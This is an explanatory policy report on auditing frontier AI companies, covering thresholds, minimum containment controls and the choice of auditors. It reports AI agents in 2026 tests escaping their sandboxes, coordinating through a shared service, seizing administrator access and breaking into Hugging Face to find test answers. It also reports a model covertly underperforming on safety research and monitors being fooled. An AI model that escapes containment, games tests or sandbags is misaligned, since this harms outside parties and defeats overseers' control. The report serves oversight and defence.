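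Suppose 100 novices try a laboratory procedure with a model's help and 30 succeed, while only 20 of another 100 succeed using a search engine. Are ten extra successes "significant", or "meaningful"? The first four frameworks do not give a number, so each company would decide for itself. (Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so the companies might also disagree about whether the model had helped at all.)

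xAI does give a number, but for something else. It measures whether the finished product refuses to answer, whereas the others ask mainly what the model could do for someone. A model with expert knowledge of nerve agents and very reliable refusals would satisfy xAI's limit and still cross Anthropic's threshold. This difference becomes important if a thief copies the model and removes the refusals.

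The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. For its higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Meta's "uniquely" criterion depends on what other tools already offer, so a rival's careless release could make Meta's model look less dangerous.

### The EU's Code of Practice and ISO/IEC 42001

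Two texts written outside the companies use the same wording for every company. One is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The Commission published it in July 2025. Signing it is one way for a company to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

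The chapter contains ten commitments. Every signatory must assess the same four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company must run lighter tests at points during development that it has chosen in advance, usually bring in outside evaluators, and report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. It must also define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. But each company chooses where those levels lie, so signatories can follow the Code's common procedure and still use different thresholds.

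ISO/IEC 42001 has even less to do with a model's capabilities. It requires a company to set an AI policy, assess its risks, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and a company may omit any of them if it records a justification. Accredited auditors can certify companies against the standard, and Anthropic has been certified since January 2025. Certification is reasonable evidence that a company has a working system for managing AI risk, but a company with lax criteria could also be certified if it documented them carefully and applied them faithfully.

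None of these texts provides the common test that the accord's auditors need. The Frontier Model Forum reports that no technical standards exist for evaluating frontier capabilities, which makes it difficult to compare different assessors' results.

### Clauses an outsider could not test

Some existing commitments are easy to check. Anthropic promises to produce a risk report every three to six months and to show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. OpenAI announced in November that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An auditor could quickly test this by giving the order and timing how long the output takes to stop.

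Other clauses depend on the company's own judgement. Anthropic will publish an analysis within 30 days of "determining" that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The 30 days do not begin until the company reaches a conclusion it may want to avoid. The model's first day of internal use would be a better trigger because it leaves a record.

Some thresholds are hard to check because they depend on what would have happened under different conditions. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and the company would consider it crossed if progress doubled for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. In the policy's example, models normally improve each year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in scale, so doubled progress would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). To apply this threshold,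 an auditor would need to know how fast progress would have been without AI's help. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July, and notes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Promises that depend on competitors are also hard to test, because an outsider would have to know what each company knew about the others. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

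Sometimes the test used to measure a model is secret. Under the American executive order of June 2026, agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Only an auditor with a security clearance could check the result, though there are good reasons to keep such a test secret.

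A safety goal can be specific enough to check but still lack an independent judge. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal for the company's own method of finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. By January 2027, the method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's public reward programme combined. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October, after comparing its automated system with five months of outside submissions. The goal had a deadline and a clear comparison, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

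In general, outsiders can test the clauses about schedules and paperwork, but the most important clauses depend on the company's judgement. Anthropic commissions a third-party review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedure, not "substantive outcomes". The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly criticizes OpenAI's framework for including little about how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, or about the tests themselves.

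### The accord's promise, written out in full

The table below shows one part of the accord's promise on internal controls, monitoring for hacking ability during training, written as a full requirement. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Aim | Find out that a model has gained a dangerous ability to hack before it can use that ability outside the laboratory |
| Required action | Run the standard's hacking test on the latest saved copy of the model, using a version without training to refuse, and act on the score |
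| Trigger | 14 days since the last test, or 25% more training compute since then, or a decision to give the model internet access, whichever comes first |
| Measure | Score within 48 hours. The threshold is 87 of 200 tasks solved, with ten attempts allowed at each, and the first score counts. Within 24 hours of a score at or above it, pause training and restrict the model to named staff until the standard's safeguards for that level are in place |
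| Evidence | An automatic record of each saved copy, the compute used, the test version, every attempt, the score and the time of any action, kept for three years |
| Auditor's test | Work out from the computing centre's records when tests were due, and compare. Rerun five tests on saved copies. Trace every score of 87 or more to the action that followed |
| Permitted exceptions | One delay of up to three days in each training run if the test system fails, signed the same day by the head of safety |

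The threshold is set at 87 of the 200 tasks to allow for chance. Suppose the drafters want to identify any model that can solve half of all tasks of this kind. Such a model would average 100, but its score would typically vary by about seven tasks in either direction. It would fall below a threshold of 100 nearly half the time, but below 87 only about 3% of the time. The lower threshold would also cause some false alarms, since a model that can solve only 40% of such tasks would reach it about one time in six.

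OpenAI was similarly cautious in August 2026. After several days of tests on Astra, then an unreleased model, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence, and *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached it. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A rule that required certainty would not have applied until this confirmation, 25 days after the first announcement.

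The drafters can also calculate how long a model could be dangerous before anyone has to act. If it crosses the threshold just after a test, the next test could be 14 days away, the score could take two more days, and the deadline for acting could be a day after that. The total is 17 days, or 20 with the permitted delay. If that is too long, the drafters can shorten any of these periods.

Testing more often takes more staff time, though. A training run that grows from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations would need at least ten tests under the 25% rule. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing was taking up time its teams could have spent improving the tests. The fortnightly test therefore has to be short and automatic. When a score first reaches, say, 70, experts could carry out a fuller assessment to try to draw out everything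 the model can do.

Suppose a model solves 71 tasks on 1 March, 79 on 13 March and 88 on 25 March. The last score arrives at noon on 26 March, and engineers pause the run and restrict access 21 hours later, at nine the next morning, so both auditors pass the company. If a manager had instead dismissed the 88 as a fluke, ordered a second test, got 84 and let training continue, both auditors would have failed the company, because the first score counts. Without that rule, a company could keep testing until it got a low enough score. Five tries with fresh tasks would raise its chance of avoiding the pause from 3% to about 13%.

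The auditors would agree on whether the company met the requirement, but they could both be wrong about the danger. Setting the threshold for concern at half of these tasks is still a judgement, and the standard should include the reasons for it.

### How a good requirement goes bad

A company could follow this rule perfectly and learn nothing from it if the test runs every fortnight and software files scores that nobody reads. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a checkbox exercise, and they would let auditors define their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. For the hacking test, an auditor could insert a false score of 120 without warning and time how long somebody takes to move to pause the run. The auditor should also be free to report that a company meets the wording of a rule but defeats its aim.

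Companies may also be tempted to move a threshold after a bad result. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released the first model it held to that standard. Anthropic published its reasons, which may well be right, but the close timing makes it hard for an outsider to tell a correction from an excuse. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 just as Astra approached the Critical level. OpenAI later declared that Astra had reached that level, so a badly timed revision does not prove bad faith.

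A common standard can remove most of the suspicion about threshold changes by setting when they take effect. A stricter threshold could apply immediately, while a looser one would apply only to models whose training starts after the change. The company would then still have to judge its current model by the old threshold, even if it considered that threshold too strict.

An AI company wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, so it could train its model to fail those particular tasks while leaving the underlying skill intact. The remedy is to keep the tasks secret, as Hassabis proposed, and replace some of them regularly. Suppose the standards body replaces 50 of the 200 tasks each quarter with new ones of equal difficulty, and a model solves 40% of the 150 remaining tasks and 60% of the new ones. A gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 70, so the auditor has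 good reason to examine the training data. New tasks will not help if the model recognises that it is being tested and underperforms on all of them, and auditors do not yet have a dependable remedy for that.

Even a sound requirement will become outdated as new models appear. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and five of those revisions came within five months. A standards body that takes three years to produce each edition could not keep up, but it could separate the lasting parts of a requirement from those that need frequent revision. The aim of the hacking rule might stand for a decade, but the tasks, threshold and test interval belong in an annex that the body reviews every six months, or sooner if any model solves 180 of the 200 tasks.

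Each number in the annex should also have an expiry date, after which it becomes stricter automatically unless the body has agreed on a replacement. For example, it might fall from 87 tasks to 75. If the number simply lapsed, companies with seats on the body could block a replacement and let the rule disappear. A stricter default would give them a reason to agree on a new number. Audit findings should expire too. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state its assumptions and lapse when an important one stops being true. For example, an auditor's conclusion about a model in March should not be applied to the model that replaces it in June.

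## Setting minimum technical controls for every company

The fortnightly hacking test measures how dangerous a company's model has become, but a common standard also needs minimum controls to contain the model. The incidents of 2026 are the best guide to what those controls should be. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models taking hacking tests had broken into other organisations' computers.

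### What happened at the three companies

OpenAI's incident was the most elaborate. The company ran its tests in an environment with no direct internet connection and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents (models that act through software tools) could still reach a shared service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs began leaving each other messages on this service in May. By 26 May, some had found a flaw in it that gave them access to the internet.

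OpenAI had several chances to notice this activity. One internal team saw some of it in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to a hacking test but said there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders closed the route the agents had used, and testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July.

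Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that the company found after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search 141,006 of its own test runs. All three happened in or around environments built by Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI companies. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models did not have to escape from anything to get online. One model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran during the hour or so it was available. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts that the first search had missed.

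Meta's case looks similar, though the company has said much less about it. In August it announced that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another organisation's service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a "full retrospective" once it had the facts. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked what an auditor would ask about containment, real-time detection of unusual behaviour, and who at Meta could authorise tests with reduced safeguards.

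### Seven families of control

A common framework could group its minimum controls into seven families. Many of the controls below are based on measures that OpenAI or Anthropic adopted after their incidents, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Family | Purpose | Possible minimum | Evidence it leaves | Sign that it is failing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation of test environments | Keep a model under test away from real systems | No internet by default, two independent barriers, and a check of both before every evaluation | Dated results of each check; network records | A connection to any address outside the approved list |
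| Permissions and credentials | Limit what an agent can do if it misbehaves | A separate credential for each run, which covers only that task and expires with it | An automatic record linking each credential to a run | Accounts that no person requested |
| Logging and monitoring | Notice misbehaviour in time to act | Logs that agents cannot edit, and live monitoring of every test or training run that involves tools | Logs, alerts and reviewers' decisions | Runs without a monitor; a growing backlog of alerts |
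| Authority and means to stop | End harmful activity before it spreads | Someone on duty at all hours who can stop any run without asking permission | Timed records of drills and real stops | Copies still running after the order |
| Safeguards against cyber, biological and chemical misuse | Keep users from getting help with attacks or weapons | Filters on every public route to the model, and written approval for each exception | Test results; a list of exceptions with end dates | A reported weakness that still works a week later |
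| Protection of model weights | Prevent theft of the model itself | A list of every copy, few people with access, and a cap on outgoing data | Access records; daily totals of outgoing data | A copy missing from the list |
| Incident response | Limit the harm and find the cause | One register for safety and security incidents, a warning to affected outsiders within 24 hours, and independent approval before restarting | The register, with the time of each step | Outsiders discover the incident first |

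### Isolation and credentials

A simple check before each test would probably have prevented the Anthropic and Meta incidents. Someone tries to reach an outside address from inside the test environment, and the test does not start if anything answers. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The partners should also have the model look for weaknesses in the environment, under close human supervision and without an internet connection. Both companies' incidents involved environments from the same supplier, so the standard should also apply to suppliers and hold the AI company responsible for checking them.

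The same check would not have protected OpenAI, which had tested its environment, because nobody knew about the flaws in the package service. The remedy for unknown flaws is a second, independent barrier. If one barrier fails at random on one run in 10,000, it would fail about 14 times over 141,006 runs. With a second barrier just as reliable, the chance of both failing on the same run even once would be roughly one in 700.

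This only holds if the failures are unrelated, and they often aren't. A wrong setting usually affects a whole batch of runs, and two barriers that rely on the same shared service can fail together. The standard should therefore make companies list what each barrier depends on, and count two barriers as one if their lists overlap. OpenAI says it now has separate network controls around each test environment and around the wider computing cluster. It also says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

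Some realistic tests need internet access, and a flat ban would rule them out. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a live connection in its own testing, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The standard could allow an exception for such tests if the company shows beforehand that its monitor can end a run as soon as the model goes outside the test's limits.

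The choice of test questions also affects safety. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face incident, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that couldn't find an honest solution looked for dishonest ones. Anthropic tells partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. A standard could require this check, and require companies to give the model an acceptable way to give up.

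An agent's credentials determine how far it can go once something has failed. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for the package service, and in June agents used it as a first step towards gaining administrator control. Giving each run its own short-lived credential would have made that step harder and let responders identify the run responsible. When OpenAI cleaned up on 20 July, it removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Comparing accounts with staff requests every day could have exposed such accounts much sooner.

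But a rule about credentials would not have prevented the whole incident. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, and agents were on the internet again by 8 July.

### Monitoring and the people who read the alerts

Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitors while investigating this incident, so they may do less well on the next one.

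Anthropic had a similar gap. It monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The runs in its four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic did not discover the January incident until August.

The minimum controls should cover every run in which a model can use tools, including internal tests and tests at a partner's site. Coverage is easy to measure. If the computing cluster recorded 50,000 such runs in a week and the monitor recorded 47,000, then 3,000 runs were not monitored.

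A monitor also needs access to more than the model's reasoning. Anthropic tested its new after-the-fact monitors on the old transcripts and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident involving the malicious package. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this claim as true. A network monitor would have recorded a connection to a real address regardless of what the model wrote. Some failures leave no network record, however. For example, OpenAI reported in November that its monitors mostly missed a model's covert underperformance on safety research.

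Monitoring is only useful if someone can deal with the alerts. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, producing 1,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, every day. The company would need seven reviewers working at any given time, and about 30 in total to cover every shift, including weekends.

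A company with ten reviewers a day could clear only 480 of those alerts. By the end of a week, 3,640 would be waiting.

Tired reviewers can also miss real alerts. If five real alerts arrive each day among 1,000 false ones, a reviewer who dismisses every alert will be right 99.5% of the time. Anthropic found a similar problem in its training programme, where human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the faulty environments that automated monitors flagged.

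The company could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would miss more real trouble. Or it could have a second model sort the alerts before people review them. If that model removes 90% of the false alarms, 100 remain, and two people can review nearly all of them in a day. At the largest scale, the sorting has to be automated. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents to about 481 million transcripts, a first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At ten minutes per transcript, people would have needed about 190,000 shifts to review them.

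Automated sorting creates a risk that the second model will discard a real alert. A standard could address this by requiring people to review a random sample of what the model discards. Suppose it discards 900 false alarms and one real alert each day. If reviewers checked 50 of these a day, which is about one person's work, they would have roughly a four in five chance of finding at least one real alert within a month. That is slow, but without the sample the company might never learn that it was losing real alerts.

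### Stopping a model

On 27 June OpenAI had a working alert and people on duty to investigate it, but the test kept running. The weak point was the decision about whether to stop it, since the company was capable of stopping a model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that it had paused a different, unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

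OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. In Anthropic's internal hacking tests, a new live monitor goes further by blocking the action and ending the task before alerting a person.

A common standard could adopt the 30-minute rule almost as it stands. If the rule covered all alerts, the company with ten reviewers would have to pause hundreds of harmless runs a day, which would give it a strong reason to hire more reviewers or build a better monitor. A company might respond by classing fewer alerts as severe, so the standard would have to define "severe". The definition could sensibly start with any attempt to cross a network boundary.

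The person on duty also needs to know where the model is running. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the incident, but on 29 July they shut down another version they had since identified. The 35-second stop that OpenAI announced in November does little to stop a copy that nobody has listed. A drill should start with the name of a model and measure the time until every copy has stopped, including any at a partner's site.

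### Misuse safeguards

Most customers use a model through filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The companies had turned off many of these safeguards when the incidents happened, which makes the incidents useful evidence about them. OpenAI found that giving a model the instructions and software that customers get could reduce its tendency to attack computers outside its task more than a hundredfold. Anthropic calculated that the cyber filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

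Turning safeguards off is therefore a serious decision, though testers sometimes have to do it to measure what a model can do. A reasonable minimum is written approval from a named person outside the testing team, with an end date and a list of the extra controls that will apply while the safeguards are off. The written approval would also answer the senator's question about who authorised what.

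The list of exceptions should include customers and contractors. In April 2026, Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had used its restricted Mythos model through a vendor's environment, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. If every user at a vendor has a personal login, the company can at least find out whose access the group used.

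Filters miss some misuse, so companies also need to investigate suspicious accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including hacking and biological misuse. An auditor can't tell from a count of disrupted operations how many went unnoticed, so they would also want to see how many planted test accounts the company caught.

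Different kinds of misuse call for different levels of strictness. Many people who ask for help with hacking are defending their own systems, and a very strict filter would stop them from fixing flaws. Far fewer people have a legitimate need for help with the most dangerous steps in making a pathogen or a nerve agent, so a standard can accept more wrongly blocked requests there. The standard might require specialists to try to get forbidden help from the finished product before each release, with a higher pass mark for biology and chemistry than for hacking. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* assesses the model reportedly involved in Meta's incident for chemical, biological and cyber risks, among others. Developers can use results from tests of a model's abilities to decide which safeguards it needs, but they have to test it with those safeguards switched on to find out whether they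 work.

### Model weights and RAND's security levels

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's filters or monitors, so theft bypasses most of the other controls.

Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI moved the affected models into restricted storage and removed the copies left in their original research locations. A cap on outgoing data also helps because weights are very large files. Copying a two-terabyte model from a system that can send out only ten gigabytes a day would take 200 days, and someone has a good chance of noticing in that time.

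How much protection is enough depends on who wants the weights. The research organisation RAND proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop:

- Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for an easy target.
- Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and the company's own insiders.
- Level 4 should stop the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies.
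- Level 5 should stop those agencies when the theft is a top priority for them.

The levels quickly become much harder to meet. RAND assumed that level 3 attackers would be about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million to spend, and that level 5 attackers would be about 1,000 people with years and up to $1 billion. It judged that protecting weights from the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years.

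A common standard could match these levels to what a model can do. A model that cannot do much harm might need level 2, one that can help a novice make a known weapon might need level 3, and one that can break into well-defended systems without guidance might need level 4. Companies would then have to define the levels the same way. Anthropic's 2025 revision, which excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard, would not have met RAND's level 3, which covers insiders.

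RAND's levels are also hard to test directly, because an auditor cannot hire a state hacking agency to find out whether a company has reached level 4. RAND therefore listed example measures for each level, and in practice an auditor would mostly check those. A company could adopt every measure on the list and still have its weights stolen in an attack that RAND did not foresee.

### Responding to an incident

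On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own models were probably responsible. The companies made the connection when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

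OpenAI had most of the clues much earlier, but different people held them. The leaders who handled the 5 July discovery did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, although a team had seen it in late May. A single register would have brought together the May observation, the June alert and the July discovery. It should also accept warnings from staff. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about model security months before the break-in.

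The rule about restarting might have made the most difference. Testing resumed two days after responders found that agents had taken over the package service. If someone outside the testing team had needed to sign a statement explaining how the agents got out and what else they had done, the company would at least have had to ask about the agents' messages. That person might still have approved the restart, because no one knew about the next flaw yet.

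The 24-hour deadline for warning outsiders seems achievable. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found evidence of a link. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified the affected organisations the following Monday, so it would have missed the deadline by about two days. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed the intrusion. In October, the government's task force also told companies to report rogue behaviour and correct it immediately, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

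A company should be slow to declare an incident closed. In July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because the models had written that they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had changed its mind and concluded that the models were reckless and their reasoning was biased towards carrying on. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the targets were real, it generally continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Fixing only the internet connection in July would have left this problem in place. The standard could require a second review after 60 days, ideally involving an outsider. OpenAI brought in the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine its models' behaviour, and METR is also investigating Anthropic's incidents.

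### One rule for companies with different systems

A standard has to apply to companies with different technical setups. OpenAI hosted its own package service, Anthropic and Meta used environments from a supplier, and another company might rent everything from a cloud provider. The standard can require identical measures from every company, require equivalent outcomes, or set tiers of requirements.

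Identical measures work best where differences between companies' systems hardly matter. Every company can keep a register, have someone on duty who can stop a run, and list every copy of its weights. There is little reason to let companies negotiate these requirements, and customers can compare the results directly.

For isolation and monitoring, requiring an outcome, such as stopping a staged escape within five minutes, works better than requiring a specific technology, because a rule about one kind of virtual machine would be useless to a company with a different design. Each company could propose its own method, but it should have to prove that the method is at least as good, and the approval should expire after a year or after any major change to the system. Otherwise, companies will gradually come to count whatever they already do as equivalent. The standards body could also publish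 each approved method, with sensitive details removed, so that smaller companies could copy it instead of paying for their own proof.

Tiered requirements suit controls that are expensive and matter more as models improve. OpenAI already has a simple tiered system. It requires chain-of-thought monitoring of all training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the Hugging Face incident. For the more capable Astra class, it also requires monitoring of all other use with tools.

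A company could easily put a model in too low a tier. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never intended to release. Tiers based on public release would have put it at the bottom. Even a capability score can mislead, because Sol with its safeguards off is more dangerous than the version customers use. The tier should therefore depend on the model as it is running, including its tools, permissions and active safeguards.

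Before a new model has been tested, the cautious rule is to place it in the highest tier its developers think it might plausibly reach, then move it down if the results allow. A company that expected a modest model would lose a few days to unnecessary precautions. If models started in a lower tier instead, a company whose model belonged in a higher one would learn this only after running the hacking test with the weaker controls.

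## Choosing and qualifying the auditors

Checking these controls takes an unusual mix of skills. The audit team needs someone who can judge whether a hacking test drew out everything a model can do, and someone else who can spot that a weekend is missing from the access records. Whoever signs the report must also be willing to fail a company that could hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

The companies that signed the September accord promised an "independent external auditor or evaluator". Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs an assessment firm that would probably gain from stricter rules, but anyone can confirm these omissions by reading the accord.

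### Whom the companies have named

Two of the six signatories had announced outside assessors before the December deadlines. Anthropic named three in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026): METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models; SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks; and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic was also in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

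OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, and presented this as meeting its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of all four choices but thinks the arrangement falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

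The position of Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX is less clear. They have until 31 December to hire an auditor, and the Reuters report on the December deadlines, which The Jerusalem Post carried, names no auditor for any company. The White House's wording has also narrowed, from an "auditor or evaluator" in September to an "external auditor" in the Reuters report. Nobody has explained whether a specialist in testing models still counts.

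### The candidates

Specialist evaluators know the models best. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, Apollo Research concentrates on deception, and Transluce studies what happens inside a model. But these organizations are very small. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20. Placing a team of six at each of the six signatories would take 36 people, which might be METR's entire staff.

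The big accounting firms have many people who can sample records, interview night-shift staff and document a conclusion, but few who could tell whether a model was deliberately underperforming on a test. The American accountants' professional body, the AICPA, is trying to close this gap with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that works on insuring AI. According to Desai, their joint offering combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

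Testing and certification firms such as UL Solutions, which began in the 1890s as a laboratory backed by fire insurers, are good at running the same test thousands of times and getting comparable results. But they mostly certify products that stay the same, such as kettles, while an AI company may retrain its model several times within three months of a test.

Insurers' assessors have an unusual reason to be accurate, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But this incentive applies only up to the policy limit. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million loses the same amount whether a model causes $500 million or $50 billion in damage, so it has little financial reason to study the worst disasters.

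Government institutes take no fees from the companies, and they are the natural choice for anything classified. Brundage and colleagues reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while the American centre had much less.

Rival companies have the most skilled people but also the strongest conflicts of interest. An engineer who finds a flaw at a rival could exaggerate it or quietly copy the surrounding design. Two companies that review each other every year could also become lenient with each other. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some people thought Musk's proposal for such reviews was unlikely to happen because the competition is so fierce.

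| Candidate | Expertise | Capacity | Independence | Access to secrets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist evaluators | Strong on models, less experienced with company-wide controls | A few dozen people each at most | Some refuse the companies' money, but personal ties are close | Already inside two companies |
| Accounting firms | Strong on records and controls, weak on models | Large | Formal rules, but the client usually pays | Long practice with confidential files |
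| Testing and certification firms | Strong on repeatable tests | Large, with few frontier specialists | The manufacturer usually pays | Used to trade secrets |
| Government institutes | Strong on models and weapons | Over 100 technical staff in Britain, far fewer in America | No fees, but exposed to politics | Best placed for classified material |
| Insurers' assessors | Strong on the cost of failures, new to frontier models | Small so far | Good up to the policy limit | Whatever the policyholder agrees to show |
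| Rival companies | The strongest | Large | Very poor | Companies have good reason to refuse |

No candidate does well on every criterion. An accounting firm could lead the audit, with specialists examining the models and a government institute handling the classified parts, but somebody would have to coordinate their work.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) studies how outsiders should audit frontier companies and advocates for such audits. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, heads it. AVERI also helped found the AI Evaluator Forum, where evaluation organisations agree on common terms for their work. It is not an official regulator of auditors, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that policymakers create a separate body for that role.

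### When the company chooses and pays

Suppose an auditor charges an AI company $5 million a year and hopes to keep the work for ten years. A harsh report at the end of the first year puts $45 million of future fees at risk, because the company can hire another auditor without giving a reason. The report may also deter other clients. Even an auditor who isn't corrupt may therefore label a borderline finding "an opportunity for improvement".

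The usual first safeguard is to pay the auditor the same fee whatever they find. More than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, called for this in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). This safeguard is necessary but protects only the current fee, and Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor may still believe future work depends on a favourable result. The signatories therefore also want funding that continues after an unflattering report.

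Other professions limit how much an auditor can depend on one client, typically to 10% or 15% of its yearly fees. These limits would be hard for a specialist firm to meet in frontier AI because there are so few clients. If the firm audited all six signatories for equal fees and did no other work, each would supply 16.7% of its income, which exceeds both limits. To bring each client down to 10%, it would have to earn 40% of its income elsewhere.

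Curi reports that METR avoids this problem by taking no funding from frontier companies. But METR still needs those companies to give it access to their models, and an evaluator that expects to ask for access to the next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. Personal ties are also a concern. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended.

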